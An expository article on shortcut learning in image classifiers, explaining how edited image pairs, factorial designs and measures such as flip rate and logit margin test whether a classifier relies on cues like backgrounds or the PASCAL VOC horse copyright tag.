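# Edited images as tests for shortcut learning in image classifiers

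## Why a correct prediction can rest on the wrong cue

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cow" or "camel". Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labeled examples, and they can reach high accuracy by relying on something that merely accompanies the object, such as the meadow under a cow or a printed mark in the corner of the photograph. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One way to test for it is to edit an image so that only the suspected cue changes, then compare the classifier's outputs before and after.

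### From pixels to a predicted class

A digital image reaches the classifier as a grid of pixels, each of them a few numbers that give its color. The network transforms these numbers in many successive layers. As Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, describe the last steps, the next-to-last layer holds a list of numbers, the features, and the final layer gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The sum for a class is its logit, a raw score that can take any value. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of the $C$ classes into probabilities:

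$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. With a logit of 2 for "cow" and 1 for "camel", the probability of "cow" is 0.73. If changing the image lowers the cow logit to 1.2, the probability drops to 0.55, but the prediction is still "cow". A cue can therefore have a large effect on the probability without changing the predicted class.

Training sets the weights. An algorithm adjusts them, step by step, to make the average error on $N$ labeled images as small as it can:

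$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $f_\theta$ for the network, $x_i$ for an image and $y_i$ for its label. The loss $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for the probability $p$ that the network gives to the correct class. The formula does not refer to animals. If grass is correlated with the label "cow" in the training photographs, a weight that raises the cow logit whenever there is grass lowers the loss, just as a weight on horns would. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that because the objective is only to minimize error, models exploit a predictive cue whether or not it fits the intended task.

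The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects several reasons why a network might learn the grass in photographs of cows when it could also learn the horns. The accompanying cue is often simpler to pick up, and training tends toward simple solutions. The cue may also be less noisy than the object itself, since grass varies less between photographs than cows do. Large networks can then memorize the few training images that break the pattern instead of learning the animal. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, add that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. When the predicted probability $p$ of the correct class is already close to 1, the loss is close to 0, and learning the horns would reduce it very little.

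### Shortcuts, context and tags

A cue is any visible feature that might influence the classifier, whether or not it should. A shortcut is a cue that the classifier relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Grass is a shortcut for "cow" if the network relies on it. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that fail to recognize a cow at the beach, and one that labeled a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

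Context is whatever surrounds the object in the image, including the background and other objects. The lake behind a duck is context. A tag is a small mark that is not part of the photographed scene, such as a photographer's signature or a hospital marker. In the best-known medical case, the tag was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of chest X-rays. A network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to identify the hospital, partly from this token. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. The network's accuracy was lower than expected on scans from new hospitals.

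*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces the two kinds of cue to different origins. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so that correlation exists in the world. A signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures comes from data collection. More careful collection can remove the signature, but removing the correlation with water would misrepresent how the birds live.

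Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe classifiers that recognized boats by water, trains by rails and, in the PASCAL VOC benchmark, horses by a copyright mark. They call these "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to read and do sums, giving its answers by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports that the horse tapped written numbers correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, it was right 89% of the time when it could still see the questioner and 6% when it could not. The horse stopped tapping when the questioner's head jerked slightly and involuntarily upward, and Pfungst could stop it at a number he chose by making the jerk on purpose.

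The horse wore blinders in both conditions, so discomfort from them could not explain its wrong answers.

### Why a held-out test set cannot settle the matter

Developers normally check a classifier by splitting their images at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. This can reveal memorization but not a shortcut, because any cue that correlates with the label in the training images also correlates with it in the test images.

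Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in a toy dataset where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this dataset: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three give correct answers on new images from the same source, so nobody can tell from those answers which rule the network follows. It had learned position, but this became clear only when the experimenters put the shapes in other corners and accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

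In real collections, the match between animal and ground is less exact, but the problem remains. Suppose 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, with equal numbers of cows and camels. A rule based only on the ground scores about 95% on a random sample from that collection, the same as a rule based on the animal that gets 5% of images wrong. On cows standing on sand, the ground rule scores 0% and the animal rule still scores about 95%, but these are only 5% of the cow images, so the difference doesn't show in the average over all images. Testing on ten times as many images from the same collection would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

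Testing on images from the same source as the training data can even make a shortcut look like an improvement. Stojnić and colleagues took ImageNet, a standard set of photographs labeled with 1,000 classes, and recompressed every training image with one of 22 JPEG settings. They randomly assigned each class a setting, which many classes shared, and varied how many of a class's images used it. People can barely see the difference between these settings, but it is present in the pixel values. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same link. On the original test images, accuracy stayed level when the link was weak and fell when it was strong.

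### Correlation, encoding and reliance

Three claims about shortcuts each need separate evidence: that a cue correlates with the label in the data, that the network has encoded the cue, and that the network's decision depends on it. People who discuss shortcuts often conflate these claims.

Correlation is a fact about the data, and checking it requires no classifier at all. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, states the condition for an attribute $a$ and a label $y$:

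$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$$

In the cow collection above, half of all images show cows, but 95% of the images with grass do. *UNMASK* points out that a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that are correlated with the label in this way. Counting cows on grass therefore shows that the network could use grass as a shortcut, but not whether it does.

To check whether a network's features encode a cue, researchers usually train a probe. They freeze the trained network, replace its last layer, and train the new layer to predict the cue from the features. If it succeeds, the features contain the cue. An earlier study probed networks that detect disease in chest X-rays, found that their features predicted the patient's race, and concluded that such networks were likely to use racial cues in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues repeated the probe with two controls, measuring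 performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features from a disease-detection network gave 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. Features from a network trained only on ordinary photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and those from a network with random weights still gave 0.67 to 0.75. Because a probe can predict race this well even from an untrained network's features, its success is very weak evidence about whether or how a disease detector uses race.

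A classifier's features can encode a trait that doesn't affect its decision. Suppose the disease logit is $h_1 + h_2$, and some trait of the patient shows up in the difference $h_1 - h_2$. A probe can recover the trait by learning to take this difference. But a change in the trait that raises $h_1$ by 1 and lowers $h_2$ by 1 leaves the disease logit unchanged.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, observed the mismatch in a vision transformer trained to count simple shapes. This type of network cuts the image into patches and carries a vector of numbers (a token) for each. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping in object tokens from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, where probes recovered the count poorly, the same swap changed the answer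 from 1 to 2. Glocker and colleagues treat a positive probe as necessary, though not sufficient, for showing that a network uses some piece of information. The middle-layer result suggests that a failed probe is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, although Huang and Chang studied a small synthetic case and probed single tokens instead of the full feature list.

A network relies on a cue if changing the cue changes its output. Stojnić and colleagues measured reliance on camera settings. They assembled three training sets of captioned web photographs in which camera settings correlated with the subject of the picture weakly, at the natural strength, or strongly. They then gave each trained network a photograph and had it find, among distractors, another picture of the same content taken with a different type of camera. The distractors came from the same type of camera as the query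 in one condition and from a different type in the other. A network that ignores the camera would do equally well in both. The performance gap between the two conditions was consistently largest for networks trained on the strongly correlated set and tended to be smallest for those trained on the weakly correlated one. The researchers treat this gap as the key signal, since the probe results for the same networks were less conclusive.

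### What an edit adds

An edit is a change to an image that is meant to alter one cue and leave the correct label unchanged. When the original and the edited version differ only in the cue under test, they form a matched pair, such as the same cow in the same pose and light, once on grass and once on sand. A trained classifier in ordinary use always gives the same output for the same pixels, so if the cow logit drops between the two images, the changed pixels caused the drop. If only the ground changed, the ground caused it. Much of the difficulty is in changing only the ground, since replacing it can also leave a seam around the hooves or alter the light on the animal.

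Editing an image can show whether a cue causes a classifier's prediction, which is more than machine learning can usually establish about causes. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) notes a common view that a relationship is causal if changing one variable changes the other. It adds that models train on static snapshots of the world, where nobody can make such changes. This limits what training photographs can show about cows and meadows, but anyone with access to the classifier can run it again on altered pixels. The other common tool, a heatmap, marks how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction, according to an explanation method.

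A drop in performance after the edit shows that the classifier depends on the context, but not whether that dependence is a fault. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to calling every regular pairing of object and background "spurious". CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels, labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" but labelled the whole picture correctly. With an apple, the context misled it: it labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%. The paper also cites an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on objects had missed. All the images came from ImageNet, so this figure measures how well backgrounds predict labels within one collection and may not hold outside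 it.

*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for testing reliance on backgrounds, proposes that useful context becomes harmful when it alone is enough to trigger a class with no object of that class in the image. The hillside labeled as sheep when no sheep were present meets this standard. The standard seems too narrow as a general test, however, because a background can also override an object in plain view, as it did with the apple.

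Bell and Wang surveyed how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious and found four grounds: the cue is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalize to new data, a human would not use it, or its use does harm. All four apply to the hospital token. Grass under a cow is harder to judge. A person who sees a brown smudge in a distant pasture will also guess "cow", and that is a good guess for a camera that only watches that pasture. But an app that has to name animals anywhere in the world will make errors if it relies on grass, for example when a cow is on a beach.

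## The horse tag and the sports car on a meadow

Some classifiers recognized horses in PASCAL VOC photographs by a copyright tag. This shortcut is easier to judge than relying on grass to recognize a cow, because grass may be fair evidence in some settings, while a copyright tag is never part of what "horse" means. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) tested the shortcut by editing the tag out of a horse photograph and into a picture of a sports car. Both classifiers it compared are old designs by now, so the experiment is of interest for its logic and not as evidence about current models.

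### Two classifiers with the same score for horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 classes of object. One photograph can have several labels, such as "horse" and "person", so a classifier for this benchmark gives a separate yes or no for each class.

One of the two models used Fisher vectors, a technique that was common before neural networks took over the field. The procedure starts by turning the photograph gray and describing many small patches by the directions of the edges in them. It compares these descriptions with 256 typical patterns from the training images, and records in a long list of numbers, the Fisher vector, how the patches in one region of the image deviate from those patterns. It does this for eight overlapping regions: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. A linear classifier then weights all the numbers and adds them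 up:

$$s = b + \sum_{r=1}^{8} w_r \cdot v_r$$

Here $v_r$ is the Fisher vector of region $r$, $w_r$ holds the learned weights for that region, and $b$ is a constant. The classifier outputs "horse" when the score $s$ is above zero. Since the bottom left quarter has its own weights, training can make a pattern there affect the score much more than the same pattern elsewhere.

The other model was a deep neural network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it 20 outputs and trained it further on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. They evaluated both models on the 2007 test images.

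The measure was average precision. For the class "horse", one sorts all test images by their horse score, from highest to lowest. At each image that contains a horse, one notes what share of the images so far contain horses. The average precision is roughly the average of these shares. A model that ranks every horse image above all the others gets 100%.

On horses the Fisher vector model scored 80.45% and the deep network 81.60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On most other animals the deep network was far ahead, with 76.17% against 42.28% on dogs, 74.04% against 49.58% on sheep, and 61.10% against 47.60% on cows. Averaged over all 20 classes, the deep network scored 72.12% and the Fisher vector model 59.99%. Someone comparing the models by these scores would have worried about the Fisher vector model's results on dogs and sheep, and would have had no reason to check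 its results on horses. In hindsight the horse score was a little suspicious, since a model that does so poorly on cows and sheep shouldn't do so well on horses.

About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets had a copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner. The tagged photographs came from one horse-themed collection online. The benchmark had been in use for almost a decade before anyone reported the tags. The researchers noticed them because heatmaps for the Fisher vector model highlighted that corner, while heatmaps for the deep network highlighted the horse and its rider.

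### Four images

A heatmap suggests which parts of an image a classifier relied on, and editing those parts tests whether it did. Lapuschkin and colleagues started with a horse photograph from the benchmark that included the tag, and the Fisher vector model correctly detected the horse. When they removed only the tag, the model no longer detected a horse.

For the opposite test, they made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The model correctly gave "no" for "horse". When they added the copyright tag to the same picture, the answer changed to "yes".

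| Image | Object | Surroundings | Tag | Horse detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark photograph | horse | as photographed | present | yes |
| Same photograph, edited | horse | as photographed | removed | no |
| Composed picture | sports car | green meadow | absent | no |
| Same picture, edited | sports car | green meadow | added | yes |

The two horse images differ only in the tag, and they show that the tag was necessary for detecting that horse. Without it, the rest of the photograph, including the whole animal, did not lift the score above zero. The two car images also differ only in the tag, and they show that adding it was sufficient to produce a detection in a picture with no horse. Horses often stand on grass, but the untagged car image shows that the meadow alone was not enough to cause the false detection.

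Testing edits in both directions also makes it less likely that the model reacted to traces of the editing rather than to the tag. Retouching a corner might disturb a classifier that depends on edge patterns, but the disturbance would have had to lower the horse score when the researchers removed the tag and raise it when they added one. A simple reaction to tampering would not produce these opposite effects, though a more complex one could. The four images don't show whether the model responded to this particular copyright line or would have responded to any small lettering in the same place.

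In the main text, Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the car's prediction as changing from "car" to "horse". In the appendix, they describe the horse detector as changing from "no" to "yes". The appendix's description is safer because it fits the model's design better. The model gives 20 independent yes-or-no answers, so its answer for "car" could have stayed at "yes" when its answer for "horse" changed.

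The Fisher vector model could not have found most horses by their tags, because four fifths of the horse photographs had none. A ranking with the tagged horses on top and all other images in random order would score far below 80%, so the model must have had other ways to find the rest. A grouping of its heatmaps suggested that it also used the combination of horse and rider, and the wooden hurdles at riding competitions. The horse pair therefore shows only that the tag was necessary for that photograph.

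### What the meadow contributed

Nobody can tell from these four images how much the meadow mattered, because no two differ only in their surroundings. The horse and the car each have the same surroundings with and without the tag, and the untagged horse and untagged car differ in both subject and scene.

This leaves open how much the car and the meadow each contribute to the horse score. Suppose the score is the sum of contributions from the object, the ground and the tag, and asphalt contributes nothing. In one version of the model, the car contributes −1, the meadow 0 and the tag +2. In another, the car contributes −2.5, the meadow +1.5 and the tag +2.

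| Picture | Score if the meadow has no effect | Score if the meadow adds 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Car on meadow, no tag | −1 | −1 |
| Car on meadow, tag | +1 | +1 |
| Car on asphalt, no tag | −1 | −2.5 |
| Car on asphalt, tag | +1 | −0.5 |

The published car images show that adding the tag was enough to make the classifier detect a horse in a picture of that car on that meadow, but the meadow may have contributed. The images fit both a classifier that needs only the tag and one that needs the tag and the meadow together. The first would falsely detect a horse in a picture of the tagged car on asphalt, and the second would correctly reject it, so such a picture would have shown whether the meadow was needed. The next section explains the factorial design, which is based on the full set of combinations of these features.

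Elsewhere in the paper, context clearly mattered to the Fisher vector model. Its heatmaps for "boat" highlighted the water at the bottom of the picture, and when the researchers showed it a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". For the deep network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat. But a wreck on land differs from a sailing boat at sea in more than its surroundings, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the water either. The researchers add, in one sentence and without a number, that the model predicted less well when the background was removed.

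The paper also includes only a few edited pictures, too few to estimate how often the edits flip the classifier's prediction. An estimate would require removing the tag from many horse images and adding it to many images of other objects. Even if the researchers had chosen their one car at random, a single flip in one trial would rule out only flip rates below 5% at 95% confidence. And illustrations are not chosen at random, since people tend to publish examples that work.

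Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared unedited horse photographs with and without the tag. They measured recall, the share of horse photographs in which a model detects the horse. The Fisher vector model's recall was considerably higher on the tagged photographs, while the deep network's was about the same on both groups. This makes it much less likely that the edited horse was an exception. But the comparison is weaker evidence than the edit that the tag itself caused the difference, because the tagged photographs came from one source and may resemble each other in other ways.

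The researchers ran into this problem with the hurdles. Both models appeared to do better on photographs with a hurdle, but the deep network's heatmaps marked the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. Photographers tend to catch a jumping horse from the front, and the researchers concluded that this view, rather than the hurdle, explained the network's success.

### Why the deep network kept its answer

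When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the deep network's decision and heatmap stayed virtually unchanged. They report only this removal for the network, not its response to the sports car. The tag may add little when the horse is clearly visible, so the test doesn't fully rule out an effect on pictures where the horse is harder to recognize, but the unchanged heatmap makes a large effect unlikely.

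Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference between the models. First, dividing the image into regions encourages a linear classifier to rely on whichever region correlates best with the label. Second, the models had different training data. The Fisher vector model was trained only on the 2007 images, a small set with little variety. The deep network was first trained on ImageNet, which is much larger and has classes for sorrel horses and zebras. It therefore already had features that responded to horse-like animals, and fine-tuning mostly had to connect them to a new label.

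Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them. The models differed in architecture, in earlier training and in the edition of PASCAL VOC they learned from. The count of one tagged horse in five is for the 2007 edition, so the tag's frequency in the deep network's fine-tuning data is also uncertain. If the tag was rare there, the network had little opportunity to learn the shortcut. To find the cause, one would train the same network on the 2007 images with and without the ImageNet stage and repeat the edit on both versions.

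The deep network had also learned a shortcut, using the plain borders that image preparation added to many aeroplane pictures. A later section discusses this.

### Later heatmaps of the same tag

Two later papers report that deep networks did respond to the tag. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained an anomaly detector, a network that gives low scores to normal images and high scores to unusual ones. The class of interest usually serves as the normal class, but they used ImageNet photographs as the normal images and PASCAL VOC horses as the anomalies, so a sound detector should mark the horse. On some pictures it instead marked the tag in the lower left corner, and on others it marked bars and fences.

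Their heatmap is more direct evidence than most. Usually a separate method computes the heatmap after the network has made its prediction, and the method may be wrong about what mattered. In this detector the heatmap is a step in computing the score. The network turns the image into a 28 × 28 grid of values $A_{ij}$, none of them negative, and the anomaly score is their sum:

$$\text{score}(X) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(X)$$

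Each value depends only on a patch of 62 × 62 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. High values around the tag therefore raise the score, but they do not show what the score would be without the tag. The same patch with the tag removed would get its own value, and the fence or the horse might keep the total high.

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied the tag in a Bayesian neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. One can draw many sets of weights, compute a heatmap for each, and keep only what nearly all the heatmaps share. The researchers took the 5th percentile at every pixel, so a pixel that is still positive counted in favor of "horse" in 95% of the draws. They write that the tag had high relevance in both pictures they show, but in their caption they name the tag for one picture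 and the human rider for the other.

They take this as confirmation that the network bases its classification on the tag. But the 95% measures agreement among draws from one network, and all the heatmaps come from the same kind of calculation. If that calculation overstates the importance of high-contrast lettering, it will do so in every draw, and the agreement will be just as high.

Liznerski and colleagues did not check the finding on their own detector by removing the tag from a horse picture or adding one to another picture, and Bykov and colleagues report no such test either. Liznerski and colleagues do mention that a classifier failed once the tag was gone, but they are citing the earlier experiment on the Fisher vector model.

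One deep network can ignore the tag while others respond to it, because a shortcut is a property of a particular trained model, not of deep networks in general. Lapuschkin and colleagues' network already had features for horses before it was trained on the task. Liznerski and colleagues' detector had to separate PASCAL VOC horses from ImageNet photographs, so any difference between the two collections was useful. If the ImageNet photographs included sorrel horses, the presence of a horse was not a reliable sign of an anomaly, but the copyright tag still was.

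Heatmaps and edits also provide different kinds of evidence. Suppose a horse adds 3 to a network's score, the tag adds 2, and the threshold is zero. A heatmap will correctly highlight the tag, but removing the tag leaves a score of 3, so the network gives the same answer.

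## How to design an edit and measure its effect

The experiment with the horse and the sports car lacked a picture of the car away from the meadow, which a planned experiment would include. Before looking at the classifier's outputs, the designer names the suspected cue, builds matched pairs, varies each cue independently of the others, adds control edits and chooses a measure.

### Naming the cue and building the pair

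The hypothesis that a classifier relies on a copyright tag is too vague to test, because the classifier could be responding to the tag's exact wording, to any lettering, or just to brightness, and each possibility needs a different edit. Replacing the tag with other words of the same size in the same place tests whether the exact wording matters. Replacing it with a plain strip of equal brightness tests whether lettering matters at all.

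The designer also has to decide what must stay the same. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) consider a classifier that recognizes doctors and may rely on gender. Their ideal edit replaces each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. This assumes that one feature can change while all others stay the same, and they note that the assumption can fail when features exclude each other. For example, an edit that turns a beach into a living room must also remove the sea.

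Some features affect others. In the causal model of *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), changing a face from young to old makes gray hair and glasses more likely. Whether the edit should include these changes depends on what it is meant to test. An edit that tests the full effect of age should let the hair turn gray, but one that tests whether the classifier relies on glasses should change only the glasses. Edits can also change several features by accident. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that changed hair color, gender and makeup in a single edit.

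Each pair therefore needs checking. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the region that the edit should affect, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside. In *Inference Dynamics* (2026), automatic checks rejected 7.2% of the pairs because the edit had damaged the object, left traces of the cue or produced visible artifacts, or because the outlines of the edited region did not agree well enough. Bad pairs are best discarded before running the classifier on them, because anyone who already knows the outputs will find it easier to see a flaw in a pair that contradicts the hypothesis.

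### Varying each cue independently

A factorial design includes every combination of cue settings. Two objects, two contexts and the presence or absence of a tag give $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ pictures. Each cue has four matched pairs of pictures that differ only in that cue, one for each combination of the other two, so the experiment shows whether the tag has the same effect on a car as on a horse.

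Varying several image properties at once quickly produces many combinations. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of synthetic images in which a program independently sets a handwritten digit's shape, texture, hue, lightness, size and position. With four to ten settings for each of these six properties, there are 54,000 combinations. Each experiment uses only three settings per property, which leaves 729 combinations, and examines two properties at a time. For example, a network might be trained to name digits from images in which each digit has its own hue, then be tested on digits whose hues don't match that pairing. The other four properties vary at random, so they cannot help the network identify the digit.

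Such a conflict between cues can also show where a wrong answer comes from. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) gave each of ten digits a texture that matched the label perfectly in training. Each classifier was a new last layer on top of one of ten fixed image encoders. Average accuracy was 98.7% on test images with matching textures and 0.5% on images with conflicting textures. When the textures conflicted, 97.5% of answers were the digit that the texture had accompanied in training. If the wrong texture had only made the digits hard to read, which the accuracies alone can't rule out, the errors would have been spread over the other nine digits.

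### Formulas for the effect

Let $x_i^{1}$ be image number $i$ with the cue and $x_i^{0}$ the same image without it. The effect on this pair is the change in the logit $z$ of the class under study:

$$\Delta_i = z(x_i^{1}) - z(x_i^{0})$$

When a classifier chooses among many classes, $z$ is better defined as the logit margin, which is the logit of the class minus the highest logit among the other classes. An edit that raises the horse logit by 2 doesn't change the probabilities or the prediction if it also raises every other logit by 2.

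Over $n$ pairs, the average effect and the flip rate are

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i \qquad\qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i^{1}) \neq \hat{y}(x_i^{0})\big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and the bracket counts as 1 if the prediction changes and as 0 if it does not.

Effects of opposite sign cancel in the average. If a meadow raises the horse logit by 1 in half of the images and lowers it by 1 in the rest, $\bar{\Delta}$ is 0 even though the meadow affects every image. The average of the absolute values $|\Delta_i|$ is 1. But this average is above zero for any edit that changes the output at all, so it is hard to interpret without the same average for a control edit.

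The flip rate is useful because it counts changed answers, which are what users of the classifier notice. But estimating it precisely takes many pairs. Even if there are no flips in 100 pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. The pairs should come from different photographs, because eight edited versions of one horse picture provide little evidence about other horse pictures.

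Two cues interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Writing $z(c,t)$ for the logit with context $c$ and tag $t$, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, the interaction is

$$I = \big[z(1,1) - z(0,1)\big] - \big[z(1,0) - z(0,0)\big]$$

which is the effect of the context when there is a tag minus its effect when there is none.

### Eight pictures of an invented detector

Suppose a horse detector has a logit of −3 for a picture of a car on asphalt without a tag. Replacing the car with a horse adds 1.5, replacing the asphalt with a meadow adds 1, and including a tag adds 3.5. The detector classifies a picture as "horse" when the logit is above 0. These numbers are invented, but they give the same classifications for the four meadow pictures as the real Fisher vector model gave for its two horse images and two car images.

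| Object | Context | Tag | Logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | meadow | present | 3.0 | horse |
| horse | meadow | absent | −0.5 | no horse |
| horse | asphalt | present | 2.0 | horse |
| horse | asphalt | absent | −1.5 | no horse |
| car | meadow | present | 1.5 | horse |
| car | meadow | absent | −2.0 | no horse |
| car | asphalt | present | 0.5 | horse |
| car | asphalt | absent | −3.0 | no horse |

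Each cue has four pairs of pictures that differ in nothing else:

| Cue | Logit change in each pair | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 3.5 | 4 of 4 |
| Object | 1.5 | 0 of 4 |
| Context | 1.0 | 0 of 4 |

The logits show that this detector uses the tag, the horse and the meadow, but counting only flips would reveal just the tag's effect. The untagged pictures have logits between −3 and −0.5 and the tagged ones between 0.5 and 3, so adding or removing the horse (a change of 1.5) or the meadow (a change of 1) never moves a logit across zero. On other photographs it could. If a horse stood out more clearly and added 2.25 instead of 1.5, the untagged picture would have a logit of −0.75 on asphalt and 0.25 on a meadow, so changing the background would flip the prediction.

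*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the same problem in trained networks. The networks learned to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with eight added cues that predicted the class, including a corner patch, a color tint and a border. Changing one cue rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven still indicated the original class. In three of five training runs, a test based on changed predictions found none of the eight cues, while a test based on the logit margin found all of them.

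Logits can mislead in the other direction, since a drop from 9 to 8 is a real effect but will hardly ever change an answer, so it makes sense to report both measures. Probabilities are less suitable for comparing effects, because the same change in the logit changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting logit. For a yes-or-no detector with logit $z$, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Moving either horse from asphalt to the meadow adds exactly 1 to the logit, but this raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.95 for the tagged horse and from 0.18 to 0.38 for the untagged horse.

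Whether two factors interact also depends on the measure. For the invented horse pictures, $I = (3-2) - (-0.5+1.5) = 0$, so context and tag do not interact on the logit scale. They also don't interact on that scale in the version of the sports-car example where the tag flipped the answer on the meadow but not on asphalt. The tag added 2 to the score in both places, and only the distance to the threshold differed. Context and tag would interact on the logit scale if the tag added 3.5 on a meadow and 2 on asphalt.

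If the edits didn't interact, one could skip most of the eight pictures and add up the effects of single edits. In Alavi's networks with four added cues, the single effects predicted accuracy on images with several changed cues almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). But a program had rendered those cues separately, whereas in a real photograph a new background can hide a tag or make it stand out, and only the full set of pictures would reveal that.

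### The average as a causal effect

Goyal and colleagues give the average effect a formal definition, the causal concept effect. A concept is any feature of an image that people can name, including the object itself. Some process $g$ turns a set of concepts and random details into an image $I$, and $f(I)$ is the classifier's output. The effect of a concept $C_0$ is

$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)\big]$$

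Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, and $do(C_0=1)$ means making the concept present while leaving all other concepts unchanged. If the edits do exactly that, $\bar{\Delta}$ estimates this quantity, with the logit as the output. In causal inference, this quantity is called the average treatment effect. The subscript $g$ matters because there is more than one way to put a car into a street scene. Pasting in the same cut-out every time and photographing the street with a car parked in it are different interventions, and they can affect the same classifier differently.

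The tempting alternative is to leave the images alone and compare the average output on those that have the concept with the average on those that don't:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid C_0 = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid C_0 = 0\big]$$

Goyal and colleagues show how much the causal effect of a feature can differ from a plain comparison of images with and without it. They used pictures of a single red or green bar, which a small network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. Because they drew the bars themselves, they could change only the color. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Recoloring had no effect on the network, so the causal effect was 0, but the plain comparison gave 0.21. With equally many bars of each kind, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal, so even a perfect classifier that ignores color will answer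 "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the network did use color. The causal effect was 0.58, and the plain comparison gave 1.00.

They repeated the experiment with photographs of bathrooms and showers, pasting one object into some of them, always at the same size and in the same place. When the object was in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, the causal effect was 0.13 and the plain comparison gave 0.23. They chose these two classes because bathrooms and showers are easy to confuse. With classes that were easier to tell apart, the network tended not to use the object, and the effect was zero. A cue that has no effect on one pair of classes may therefore affect another.

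### Taking the cue away and showing it alone

A removal test takes the cue out of an image to see whether the classifier needs it in that image. A cue-only test shows the cue without the object to see whether the cue is enough. In the invented detector, removing the tag from the picture of a horse on a meadow changes the answer to "no horse", and a tag on a picture of a car on asphalt is enough for the answer "horse". The detector still answers "horse" when a car replaces the horse in the tagged meadow picture, and it answers "no horse" when a horse stands on asphalt without a tag. The horse therefore fails both tests, but it still adds 1.5 to the logit, so failing both tests does not mean that a feature has no effect.

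Removing part of an image is hard because something has to fill the space. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave them to a ResNet-50, a convolutional network widely used at the time. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were covered first. With half of each image covered, its predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle when random patches were replaced with black squares, which look like part of a crossword grid.

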